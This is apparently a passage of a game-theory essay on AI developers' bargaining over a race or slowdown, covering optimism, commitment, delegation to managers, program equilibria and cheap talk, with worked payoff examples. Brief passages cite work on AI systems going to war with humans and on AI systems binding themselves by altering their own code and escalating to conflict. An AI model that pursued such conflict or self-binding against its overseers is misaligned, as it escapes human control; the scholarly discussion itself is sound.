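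The theorem doesn't apply easily to developers that disagree about safety. An optimist in the examples above holds a belief that the evidence doesn't support, and its rival knows this and disagrees, so they differ in their starting beliefs and not just in their information. The dice argument also relies on Alice and Bob not both being able to win. Two AI systems can both be safe, so a developer that sees its rival ready to race need not conclude that either has made a mistake. In the bargaining example, if both systems really carried a 4% risk, racing would be worth 8.4 to each developer, and both would be right to reject the slowdown. A rival's confidence is better evidence about a developer's own system when the two developers use similar technology.

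Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object to Fey and Ramsay's assumption that either side can impose a settlement by choosing to negotiate. They give an example in which war is worth 1/4 to each state and the available settlement gives one of them only 1/5. That state would rather fight, but the model lets the other impose peace. Peace then results from the rules of the game rather than from anyone's beliefs. The objection seems even stronger for an AI race, where a developer cannot stop its rival from racing just by offering to talk.

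In Slantchev and Tarar's model, one state makes a final offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. A generous offer satisfies either kind of opponent, while a low one satisfies only a weak opponent. A state that is confident its opponent is weak risks the low offer. A strong opponent rejects it and fights, so war happens exactly when both sides are optimistic about fighting.

The same choice arises in the slowdown example if the rival makes a final offer without knowing whether the developer is accurate or optimistic, with b = 4. Either type accepts an offer of 6, which leaves the rival with 4. An offer of 2 leaves the rival with 8 if the developer is accurate, but an optimistic developer refuses it and the rival gets 2. The rival therefore does better by offering 6 only if it thinks the chance of optimism is above two-thirds. If it thinks the chance is lower, it offers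 2, and talks with an optimistic developer fail.

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) still argue that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is not always necessary or sufficient for one. In a later paper, they find that wars can begin even when both sides are pessimistic about their chances. Correcting two developers' optimism might therefore not be enough to save a slowdown agreement.

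### Waiting, deadlines and reputation

The examples so far treat bargaining as a single attempt, but real talks can continue for months. Yildiz, in *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (2003), shows that two optimists may settle at once, rather than wait for better terms, if they expect their optimism to last.

In his model, two players divide a dollar that loses value with each round of delay, and whoever makes the offer in a round has the advantage. Suppose the dollar keeps 70% of its value from one round to the next, and each player is certain of making every later offer. If only one more round remains, each expects to take the whole dollar then, which is worth 70 cents now. They would need $1.40 between them to settle now, but they have only a dollar to divide, so they wait.

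With three more rounds to come, the players agree immediately. Both know that near the end they would again hold out until the last round. A player who receives an offer in the next round will therefore accept 49% of the dollar, because waiting two further rounds for all of it is worth no more. That leaves 51% for whoever makes the offer, which is worth about 36 cents now. Each player still expects to make that offer, but together they need only about 71 cents to agree now, which is less than the dollar available. Each has less to gain by waiting because the other would hold out later.

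But this reasoning applies only to optimism about one's share of a future agreement. A developer can leave the talks to race without its rival's consent, so the rival's stubbornness doesn't limit what it expects to gain. Yildiz calls such an alternative an outside option. If only one player is optimistic about its outside option and the talks could last long enough, they end at once, either in a deal or with that player walking out. If each player is sure that its own outside option will soon be worth most of the dollar they are dividing, they cannot agree, however long the talks could last.

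An optimist may misjudge the risk of a disaster during the talks as well as the risk from racing. This resembles another version of the model, in which bargaining may break down after any rejected offer and leave both players with nothing. Yildiz finds that disagreement about the chance of a breakdown never delays a deal, though it does affect the terms. Suppose the true risk is 10% per round, one player thinks it is 5%, the other estimates it correctly, and each is equally likely to make the next offer. In an open-ended negotiation, his formulas then give the optimist two-thirds of the total on average, because it is more willing to wait and its rival accepts less to avoid a breakdown. If both put the risk at 5%, each gets half on average, and they still agree at once.

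The effect of optimism on the talks depends on what the developers are optimistic about. A developer that underestimates the danger of waiting is more patient, which is useful and doesn't by itself block a deal, but one that underestimates the danger of racing has a reason to leave the talks.

Deadlines make optimism more damaging. Just before a deadline, almost any deal is better than none, so a small difference in bargaining power can greatly change how much each side gets. Optimists therefore wait until then to settle, and according to Yildiz's survey of this research, the delay can waste about half of what they are bargaining over. The effect is weaker if nobody knows exactly when the deadline will come. A fixed date for a large training run could therefore delay a slowdown agreement, though an uncertain date would probably do less harm.

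Optimists may also delay an agreement because, as Yildiz showed in 2004, each side expects coming events to persuade the other. Two developers that each expect the next safety tests to support them have the same reason to wait. This kind of delay ends once new information becomes too scarce to be worth waiting for, and in the survey it can reduce the total by about 17%. That figure leaves out the risk of disaster if the developers keep racing in the meantime, a risk that optimists would also underestimate.

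Adding a third developer can also cause delay. Ali (2006) found that with three or more parties, even constant optimism can create periods in which agreement is impossible. These periods become very short if the parties can exchange offers quickly.

All these results assume that each side knows what the other believes. If a developer's beliefs are private, it has a reason to imitate an optimist even when it is accurate, because optimists get better terms. Yildiz expects attempts to build a reputation for optimism to cause delays like those in Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's 2000 work on bargaining and reputation. Suppose two accurate developers both pretend to have b = 4 and demand 7, and whichever gives in first gets 3. In the simplest symmetric version of this standoff, each is indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer, so each expects only the 3 it would get by giving in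 at once, instead of the 5 that honest bargaining would have given it. Whether a rival believes a developer's claim to be optimistic is a separate problem.

### Self-serving bias among negotiators

Experiments suggest that people's beliefs tend to favour their own side even when nobody plans it. Heller and Winter describe an experiment by Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) in which participants negotiated a settlement as the plaintiff or the defendant in a court case and predicted the outcome of the real case. The predictions differed significantly between the two roles. Heller and Winter also cite an experiment by Rustichini and Villeval (2014), in which people's judgements of what was fair depended on how much bargaining power the experimenters had assigned them.

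The effect of such a bias depends on the cost of going to court. In the simple model that Yildiz reviews, talks fail if the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by more than their combined legal costs as a share of the award. With $100,000 at stake and legal costs of $10,000 each, they can settle only if their estimates are within 20 percentage points of each other.

The chance of a settlement also depends on the rules that apply if talks fail. Yildiz reports that Andreoni and Madoff (2007) found, in theory and in an experiment, that winner-take-all rules magnify the effects of optimism and make settlement less likely. Under such rules, a small disagreement about who will win can lead to a large difference in expected payoffs. A winner-take-all AI race would have the same effect on talks, but through optimism about winning rather than about safety.

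Optimism doesn't explain every failure to settle. Parties settle more often when the arbitrator must choose one side's final offer than when the arbitrator can impose any outcome, and Farber and Bazerman (1989) argued that optimism alone cannot explain the difference. In the court experiments, a judge eventually rules and one party bears the loss, whereas a safety dispute in a slowdown negotiation may have no such ruling until a disaster happens and both sides lose.

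### What a slowdown deal would change

A worse shared disaster makes a developer's optimism more valuable in bargaining, at least up to a point. If a disaster in the earlier example costs each side 40 instead of 30, the true value of racing falls from 2 to 0. A developer that puts its own risk at 4% and judges its rival correctly now expects 4.8 from racing, so it gets 7.4 from a deal with an accurate rival. Its optimism gains it 2.4, compared with 2 when a disaster cost 30. Two such optimists could also reach a deal, because each fears the other's system more when a disaster is worse, and their minimum demands now add up to only 9.6. If the talks still fail, racing is worth 0 to each.

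The optimist's gain also depends on whether its rival can trust it to keep the agreement. A developer that thinks racing is safe is more tempted to cheat, as the secretly accelerating firm did in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose the rival gets 5 from the deal if it is kept, −3 if the optimist secretly cheats, and 2 from open failure. The rival will then accept up to a 37.5% chance of being cheated. If the optimist's demands have cut the rival's share to 3, it will accept only about 17%. The optimist is therefore asking its rival to take a smaller share from a less reliable partner, and good verification could make such a deal acceptable.

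Verification can have the opposite effect if it measures danger as well as activity. Counting chips or training runs can show that a developer is keeping its promises without changing the developer's view of the risk. Evaluating the system might correct the optimist, whose share would then fall from 7 back to 5. Optimists therefore have a reason to prefer monitoring limited to activity, while their rivals have a reason to insist on evaluations. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to a possible conflict between AI systems and humans. He argues that AI capabilities are so hard to measure that the two sides could easily disagree about who would win, and he recommends measuring them better.

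A shifting lead makes any agreement harder to keep. Goldstein warns that rapid growth in AI capabilities could undermine a bargain because the side gaining power will later want better terms. Fearon points out that such a shift isn't enough to cause a war, because the rising side could offer concessions now and promise more later. But nobody can enforce that promise. If a developer is pulling ahead and cannot bind itself to later concessions, its rival may prefer to race while the rival still has a chance, and the developer's optimism then doesn't help it. Commitments that depend on the other side's conduct are one possible remedy.

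Even if the lead is stable, an optimist's advantage may not last. A developer that gets 7 because of a false belief will get only 5 in the next negotiation if new evidence corrects that belief. The developer should therefore want a long agreement, and its rival a short one.

Developers might also be able to use their disagreement to reach a deal. Yildiz describes "high-low" contracts, in which litigants still go to court but agree beforehand that the defendant will pay a high amount if it loses and a low amount if it wins. Each side can bet on its own view of the case without risking an extreme result. A slowdown agreement could similarly let a developer speed up if its system passes a demanding safety test. An optimist would value this clause highly because it expects to pass, and a rival that expects the optimist to fail would expect to give up little by agreeing. Two optimists that could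 not accept any fixed division might both accept such a deal if they both trusted the test.

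## Commitment without a false belief

An optimist gains in Chicken, and in talks over a slowdown, because its rival expects it to race and so gives way. The rival would give way for the same reason to a developer that judged its own risk correctly but had visibly bound itself to race. So if a developer can commit itself to racing, optimism seems to add nothing except the harm from carelessness.

In the speed example, the most profitable false belief gains a developer no more than it could get with accurate beliefs by moving first. That false belief led a lone optimist to a speed of 6 and a payoff of 18. If an accurate developer instead fixes its speed x in advance, where the rival can see it, the rival's best reply is (12 − x)/2, so the developer gets x(12 − x)/2. This peaks at 18 when x = 6, the same payoff and speed as the optimist's.

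In the Chicken example, a developer that commits to racing gets the same payoff of 5 as a careful optimist. If carelessness adds 5 percentage points to the optimist's risk, the optimist gets only 2.5. A developer with accurate beliefs about safety can also tell when committing to race would backfire. In the Stag Hunt, it would commit to pausing, while an optimist would still race.

### How hard it is to be bound

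A commitment to race matters only if the developer would keep it after its rival had raced too. At that point, an accurate developer in the Chicken example gets −13.6 by racing and −5.8 by pausing. Whatever binds the developer to race must therefore lower its payoff from pausing by more than 7.8. A deposit that it forfeits if it pauses would have to be worth nearly as much as a safe win, which is worth 10.

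Few organisations could arrange this, because boards can reverse their own resolutions and legislatures can repeal their own laws. Buying chips in advance makes racing cheaper later, but it doesn't penalise pausing unless the developer needs the revenue, for instance to repay loans. A company that openly promised to race however dangerous its system proved would also face opposition from its regulators, staff and customers.

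An optimist needs no such device. If it is confident enough to prefer racing even against a racing rival, it won't look for a way out while the belief lasts. A sincere belief may also be harder to fake than a promise, because it affects many decisions that outsiders can observe. If carelessness lowers the optimist's payoff by 2.5, a developer that would lose more than that by binding itself would do better with the false belief, provided the rival can see it. The argument that optimism only lowers a developer's payoff is sound where developers lose little by binding themselves, but this is rarely true of organisations.

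### Delegating the decision

Owners can also keep accurate beliefs and hand the decision to someone who won't yield. As Englmaier recounts, Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a threat nobody would believe from one person can be credible from an agent with different preferences. John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms in 1985 and found that the best contracts pay managers partly for outperforming rivals, which makes the managers more aggressive.

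Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out how far owners would take this. Two owners who care only about profit each hire a manager and choose a weight α. The manager then maximises

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales

Profit is sales minus costs, so this equals sales minus α times the costs. A manager with α below 1 acts as if costs were lower than they are. This matches the optimist's error in the speed example, where the expected damage of 6 per unit of speed corresponds to the cost and the advantage of 18 to demand.

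With those numbers, Fershtman and Judd's formula gives α = 0.6 for both firms. Each manager acts as if the damage were 3.6, goes at a speed of 4.8 and earns the owner 11.52. Two developers that chose their beliefs strategically reached the same outcome through the same kind of arms race, but here both managers know that the damage is 6.

The direction of the distortion again depends on how rivals respond. If firms compete on price, owners pay managers to keep sales low, because a high price encourages the other firm to raise its own. Fershtman and Judd also find that, when firms compete on quantity, owners distort incentives less if costs are uncertain when they hire managers, and more if the firms' costs are correlated. AI developers probably face both uncertainty and correlation, because nobody knows the risk well and similar systems are likely to share it.

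This works only if the rival knows the contract. Fershtman and Judd assume it does, because contracts seldom change, managers would learn them over repeated dealings, and each owner wants them known. But a firm could publish one contract and privately agree on another. A chief executive's temperament is harder to change in secret, and Englmaier suggests hiring for personality when the law or practical difficulties rule out a suitable contract. Optimistic candidates should be easy to find. He cites a 1988 survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs in which 81% put their firm's chance of survival above 70% and a third were certain it would survive, although three-quarters of new ventures failed within five years.

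Suppose a board that estimates risk accurately in the Chicken example appoints a chief executive who puts the firm's own contested risk at 5%. The rival sees that this person will race regardless, and pauses. But if the rival races anyway, the board gains 7.8 by dismissing the chief executive and pausing. A rival that foresees the dismissal has no reason to pause. The appointment therefore works better if the chief executive is hard to remove, such as a founder who holds a majority of the votes.

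The board also can't confine the optimism to the decision to race. Englmaier cites Malmendier and Tate's finding that overoptimistic chief executives overpay for the companies they buy and make mergers that destroy value. In his model, the manager's error does limited harm because it ends when the firms' real costs are revealed, before any firm sets a price. An optimistic head of an AI company would still be optimistic when making later decisions about tests, safeguards and releases.

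Paying a chief executive who knows the true risk to race avoids the false belief, but the chief executive may still be careless about safety. In the Chicken example, a chief executive who feels less than 35% of the loss from a disaster, perhaps because pay can't fall below zero, prefers to race whatever the rival does. At 35%, an added percentage point of risk when building alone lowers the chief executive's payoff by only 0.24, compared with 0.5 for the firm, so safety still gets too little money. A commitment protects safety spending only if it covers the decision to race and leaves the safety budget with people who bear the full loss.

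### Choosing a belief because it is useful

A board can hire someone who already holds the useful belief, but it is less clear that a developer could give itself that belief. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational. Threats no longer affect what he does, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, even though the resulting actions are irrational.

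Parfit admits that the drugged man might hurt his own children, but thinks the danger is small because the man has no gun. An AI developer is in a worse position because it has made itself unable to see the danger of the system it is building. Its belief may also outlast the contest, unlike the drug.

Bernard Williams, in his essay "Deciding to Believe", doubts that anyone can acquire a belief at will. To believe something is to take it to be true, so a person who knew they had chosen a belief without regard to its truth could hardly go on regarding it as a belief. Roundabout methods such as hypnosis might work, but the person would then have to keep suppressing whatever else they knew that counted against the belief. Companies can use roundabout methods too, such as promoting cheerful managers, ignoring warnings and ending funding for awkward research. But an AI developer would have to suppress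 evidence that comes largely from safety tests, which it needs to make the system safer.

Forming an intention is no easier. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire pays before the time for drinking, and the person may keep the money without drinking. By the afternoon there is no reason to drink, and a person who foresees this seems unable to form the intention. An accurate developer has the same trouble intending to race against a racing rival. Having the intention would benefit the developer, but carrying it out would lower its payoff by 7.8.

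The difficulty arises for an agent that chooses each act for its consequences at the time. An agent can avoid it by choosing a whole policy in advance and then following it. In the Chicken example, a policy of yielding gives the rival a reason to race, and the agent gets −5.8. With a policy of racing whatever the rival does, the agent gets 5 if the rival foresees it and pauses. The agent can keep to this policy while judging its own risk correctly, and can still spend the right amount on safety.

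Holding firm is still risky, because the result is −13.6 if the rival races anyway. It is better than yielding as long as the chance of the rival racing is below 58%. The rival must also be able to recognise the kind of agent it faces. Few people or boards are consistent enough to commit this way, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, thinks that advanced AI systems could bind themselves far more easily than humans by altering their code.

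### Binding oneself on a condition

A developer can also make its action depend on what the other side has committed to. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to Schelling, who discussed conditional commitments in bargaining in 1956, and to Nigel Howard, who in 1971 studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player at a time could respond to the other's action.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets both sides do so. Each player submits a computer program that chooses its action, and each program can read the other's text. Suppose both players of a Prisoner's Dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched does worse. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma between developers, two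 such programs would both pause, giving each developer 0, while a developer that submitted a different program would get at most −4.

Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any outcome that the players can reach through independent choices and that gives each player at least its threat point. A player's threat point is the most it can get when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the Chicken example it is −5.8, because the worst a rival can do is race, and the developer's best response is then to pause. A mutual pause gives each developer 0, so programs can support it.

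The two developers might each sign a commitment to pause if the other is bound to pause in return, and to race otherwise. If both sign, both pause and each gets 0, compared with −2.27 in the mixed equilibrium. Neither has a reason to refuse, because a developer that refuses faces a racing rival and gets −13.6 by racing or −5.8 by pausing.

This removes the optimist's advantage. With the rival's action fixed, racing was the optimist's best choice whether the rival raced or paused. Now the rival's action depends on what the optimist signs, so the optimist can no longer race alone. It signs because it prefers a mutual pause, worth 0, to a contested race. It values the contested race at −3.6 even if it thinks its own system is perfectly safe, because it still fears losing to a dangerous rival.

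A developer that is optimistic about the technology in general, rather than just its own system, may refuse to sign. If it puts the contested risk at x whoever wins, it values the race at 4 − 44x, so it refuses when x is below about 9%. The rival then has to race as it promised, and both get −13.6.

Such promises need careful wording because each refers to the other. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine two retailers that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. If two players instead promise to match each other's action, more than one outcome fits, since they keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect. The solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action.

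Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce that has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, the lawyers cooperate. The arrangement is voluntary because either spouse could go without a lawyer.

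Their theorem extends this to every two-player game with a finite number of actions. Some set of voluntary commitments supports every outcome that gives both players at least their threat points, including outcomes that require a joint lottery. Two developers that couldn't pause for good might draw lots for who builds. In the Chicken example this gives each −0.4, worse than a mutual pause but better than −2.27. They could draw lots without a neutral party by each submitting a sealed 1 or 2, with one developer building if the numbers match and the other if they differ. If either developer picks its number at random, the odds are even whatever the other submits.

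### From theorem to agreement

These theorems show that restraint can be an equilibrium, but not whether developers would reach it. Kalai and colleagues call their commitments mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and note that choosing among so many equilibria takes a great deal of coordination. They think legal contracts and ordinary conversation about which contract to sign can often provide that coordination.

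*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves that any equilibrium in which players don't randomise remains an equilibrium when they submit programs instead of choosing actions directly, since each can submit a program that always takes the same action. So in the Chicken example, one developer racing while the other pauses is still an equilibrium, and an optimist can still win if its rival pauses unconditionally.

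Another danger is that one side misunderstands the other's commitment. Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call the resulting equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. They study programs that run the other side's program and respond to what it does, so they treat programs that act alike the same way. Analysing unfamiliar code has worked badly in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's code, and the top finishers ignored it. Contracts and treaties are easier to read, but two developers could still disagree about whether their promises are equivalent.

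If each developer then concluded that the other wasn't bound to pause, both would race and get −13.6. A milder penalty limits this damage. Suppose each developer promises to race with a probability of only 27% if the other isn't bound. That is just enough to deter a developer that judges the risk accurately, because its average payoff from racing would be slightly below 0. If a misunderstanding sets off both penalties, each side gets about −1.15. Deterring an optimist requires a harsher penalty. A developer that puts its own risk at 2% when building alone and 5% in a contested race would accept the pause only if the threatened probability were above about 65%.

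Commitment also requires each side to see what the other has bound itself to, but optimism needs transparency too. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) makes the related argument that players who understand each other well enough to reach a Nash equilibrium in a one-off game may often be able to reveal enough about themselves to use conditional commitments instead. If the same is true of AI developers, optimism would work best in the same conditions that would let both sides agree on something better.

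A developer may not want to reveal its private test results unless its rival does the same. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* studies commitments to disclose on such conditions, and gives examples in which they make an efficient outcome possible when the ability to disclose alone does not.

### A rival that refuses to yield

A rival that has no agreement to offer could still discourage manufactured optimism, meaning optimism that a developer cultivates or hires for its effect on others, by committing never to yield to it. A developer that expected this would expect its new chief executive to bring −13.6 rather than 5, so it would have no strategic reason to make the appointment. The rival would have to act on its commitment only if the developer made the appointment anyway.

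Refusing to yield fails if the optimism is real, because a developer that sincerely thinks its system is safe didn't adopt that belief for strategic reasons and won't drop it to avoid punishment. Both sides then race and get −13.6, which leaves the rival 7.8 worse off than if it had yielded. If the rival can't tell sincere optimism from manufactured optimism, its choice depends on how common sincere optimists are. Suppose all other developers would manufacture optimism if they benefited from it, and would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium. Refusing to yield is then better for the rival only if the chance of sincere optimism is below about 31%. If those developers would otherwise agree to a mutual pause, the limit rises to about 43%.

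Testing for sincerity doesn't solve the problem, because a board can act strategically by hiring an optimist who is entirely sincere. A rival would have to judge why the board made the appointment, and boards can usually give other reasons, such as the candidate's record. Refusing to yield also requires the rival to commit to acting against its own later interest, which is as hard for it as it was for the developer.

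### The hurry to commit

If commitment works, both sides want to commit first. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. He describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, since they threaten others when they expect to benefit and give in when threatened. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins. A side counts as first if the other learns of its commitment before making its own, regardless of which committed earlier in time.

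If both developers commit before either learns that the other has, the result is disaster. In the Chicken example, suppose each developer is equally likely to commit first, with some chance that both commit before either finds out. If only one commits, their average payoff is −0.4. If both do, each gets −13.6. Racing to commit leaves them better off than the mixed equilibrium only if the chance that both commit is below about 14%, and it always leaves them worse off than a mutual pause.

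The pressure to commit early also undermines the case for commitment over optimism. Kokotajlo argues that such agents would gain collectively by learning more before they commit, but that each gains individually by committing early, when it knows less. Suppose a safety test will put the risk of building alone at either 10% or 30%, and a developer commits to race before seeing the result. If the test shows 30%, the developer is bound to a race worth −5 to it, even if its rival gives way. It is then in the same position as an optimist that ignored the test, even though it judged the evidence correctly.

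Conditional commitments don't automatically end the race. A promise to pause if the rival pauses won't stop a rival that has already bound itself to race, so the promise must also come early. But promises made early and separately are less likely to match. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish bullying before they meet, but use different standards of a fair bargain. Each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war. Kokotajlo suggests this possibility deserves more thought but isn't certain it is a big problem.

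A later essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, initially proposed that a superintelligent AI could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. The writer then found a potentially fatal flaw, and in April 2025 claimed only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

### Voluntary promises with sanctions

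*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests a form of conditional commitment in a model of an AI race. In each round, a developer works either safely, which is slower and has a cost, or unsafely. The first to complete enough steps wins a large prize. If the winner worked unsafely, a disaster may wipe out its gains, with a probability that depends on how often it did so. Over many races, developers tend to copy those that do best.

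The best choice for the group depends on the risk of disaster and on how much faster unsafe work is. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, then by the model's formulas it is best for everyone when the probability of disaster is below about 33%. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off working safely, but competition favours unsafe work. Above 78%, safe work prevails without intervention.

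Before racing, two developers may promise each other to work safely, and the promise binds only if both make it. A developer that breaks it is slowed down, either by its partner, which also loses a little speed, or by an outside institution. One strategy in the model closely resembles "pause if you are bound to pause in return, otherwise race". A developer using it works safely with a partner that has promised to do the same, works unsafely with anyone else, and punishes partners that cheat.

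In Han and colleagues' simulations, this strategy dominates in the lower part of the middle range of risk, where support for restraint is most needed. At low risk, the most successful developers openly decline to promise safety and work unsafely. At high risk, the most successful work safely without making a promise. Punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the developer made a promise, suppresses too much of it at low risk when punishment slows the punisher little and the punished developer a lot. With voluntary promises, the regulator doesn't have to know the level of risk in advance. However, if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers promise safety and break their word. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation as one remedy.

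The developers in the model don't estimate the risk for themselves, so none of them can be optimists. The commitment scheme wouldn't restrain an optimist if one were added. If the true probability of disaster is 60% and a developer puts it at 25%, it thinks that unsafe work is best for everyone and sees no reason to promise anything. Since it has broken no promise, nobody sanctions it. Developers using the conditional strategy respond by working unsafely too, which denies the optimist its advantage but leaves both sides racing.

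## What a rival can learn from a stated belief

Whether optimism or commitment helps a developer depends on what its rival can see. In the speed example, a lone optimist with t = 3 gets 18 if its rival notices and slows down, but only 13.75 if the rival sees nothing and stays at 4. An accurate developer would get 16, so hidden optimism leaves the developer worse off.

Optimism doesn't help a developer if rivals know that optimists are common but can't tell which developers are optimists. Suppose half of all developers are optimists with t = 3. Each developer expects a rival's speed to average 4.5. Accurate developers go at 3.75 and get 14.06 on average, while optimists go at 5.25 and get 11.81. Accurate developers slow down a little because they might be facing an optimist, but they benefit from each other's caution as much as optimists do, and they avoid the optimists' error.

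Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a general version of this in 2007. In their evolutionary model, if players can't observe each other's views of the payoffs, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the true payoffs. The speed example has only one such equilibrium, in which both developers go at speed 4, so a population of hidden optimists going faster could not last.

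### A blurred view

Most rivals have only an unclear view of what a developer does. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second player observes can remove the advantage of moving first. In the speed example, an accurate developer could get 18 by visibly committing to a speed of 6. But suppose the rival sees only a report of the speed, which is occasionally wrong. If the rival is certain that the developer has chosen 6, it chooses 3 and dismisses any other report as an error. But if the developer expects the rival to choose 3 regardless, it does better by choosing 4.5, which gives it 20.25. The rival can foresee this, so it can't be certain of 6. The only stable expectation is that both choose 4, as they would if neither had committed.

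This argument assumes that the players don't randomise. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, which comes close to the full first-mover outcome when the noise is small. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, analyse a similar game with two actions. When the signal is wrong 1% of the time, the leader commits to the aggressive action with 99% probability. Because the leader occasionally does something else, the follower has reason to pay attention to the signal. The follower always gives way after a signal of aggression, and about half the time after the other signal.

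Huck and Müller also had students play the game. With 1% noise, the number of leaders choosing the aggressive action rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14. Bagwell had predicted that leaders would learn not to choose the aggressive action.

A cost of observing the leader's action can undermine commitment just as noise can. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a small amount to observe the action, payoffs in many standard games are the same as if it were hidden. A follower that already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational.

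Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, think these results depend on the unrealistic assumption that the follower is certain of the leader's behaviour, which is the only reason it ignores the evidence. If the follower has some doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs, the evidence becomes useful, and the leader can influence the follower again. A rival trying to work out whether a developer is an optimist has this kind of doubt.

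Suppose one developer in five is an optimist that will race whatever happens, and the rest are accurate and expect to yield. A rival judges which type it faces from evidence such as the developer's hiring and its executives' interviews, and this evidence is right 80% of the time. In the Chicken example, the rival pauses if it puts the chance of facing a racer above 39%. Without the evidence, it would put that chance at 20% and race. Signs of optimism raise its estimate to 50%, so it pauses. With evidence this accurate, the optimist's true payoff averages 1.28, compared with −4.64 for an accurate developer. But if the evidence is right less than about 72% of the time, it can't raise the rival's estimate above 39%, so the rival races against every developer and the optimist gets −13.6.

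Bagwell's argument is a more serious problem for a board that deliberately hires an optimist. If the rival were certain that the board had done so, the board would do better to secretly appoint a chief executive who assesses safety accurately. A sincerely optimistic developer has no such incentive.

Noise also does less harm in Chicken than in the speed example. One developer racing while the other pauses is already an equilibrium when neither can observe the other, so noisy observation doesn't rule that outcome out, though it leaves open which developer pauses.

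A rival that sometimes sees nothing is less of a problem for the developer than one that always sees poorly. In the speed example, if the rival sees the developer's speed perfectly with probability p and otherwise has to guess, the best speed to commit to is 12/(3 − p). When p is one half, the developer chooses a speed of 4.8 and gets a payoff of 17.28, which is most of the way from the 16 it gets if the rival never sees its speed to the 18 it gets if the rival always does.

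### What talk can convey

The developer's statements are the easiest evidence for a rival to obtain. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff and doesn't commit the speaker to anything. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener learns nothing from the speaker's messages. Sometimes this is the only kind of equilibrium, such as when the listener has two possible actions and the speaker always wants the same one.

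The Chicken example fits that description, because a developer does better if its rival pauses, whether the developer itself plans to race or pause. If confident statements could make the rival pause, every developer would make them, and the rival would have no reason to believe them.

Talk can convey more when the two sides' interests partly overlap. In Crawford and Sobel's model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), an informed speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and the report tends to be more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer. Suppose two developers use the same technology, and only one knows how dangerous it is. The danger is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The rival wants its level of caution to equal the danger, but the informed developer wants the rival's caution to be 0.1 higher. If each side's loss grows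 with the square of the distance from its preferred level, the informed developer can convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. If it wants 0.25 or more of extra caution, it can convey nothing.

A developer that wants its rival to slow down has a motive to exaggerate the danger of the technology in general and to call its own system safe, so the rival has reason to discount both claims.

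Comparisons may be more believable. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and only wants to make a sale. The buyer can believe the seller about which good is better because the seller doesn't care which one sells. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A rival might likewise believe a developer about which of two hazards worries it more, though not about whether either is small. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, since even a slight preference for one message could decide what the speaker says.

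Talk about intentions works differently from talk about risk. Joseph Farrell showed in 1987 that announcements that don't themselves affect payoffs can help two firms avoid both entering a market with room for only one. If one firm says it will enter and the other says it will stay out, each has a reason to do as it said. In Farrell's game, a firm that stays out gets the same payoff whatever the other does. In Chicken, a developer that pauses does worse if its rival races than if its rival also pauses. Suppose the two developers announce "race" or "pause", follow their announcements if these differ, and play the mixed equilibrium if they match. Announcing "race" gives 5 instead of −2.27 if the rival announces "pause", and −2.27 instead of −5.8 if the rival announces "race". Both therefore announce "race" and play the mixed equilibrium, as they would have without talking.

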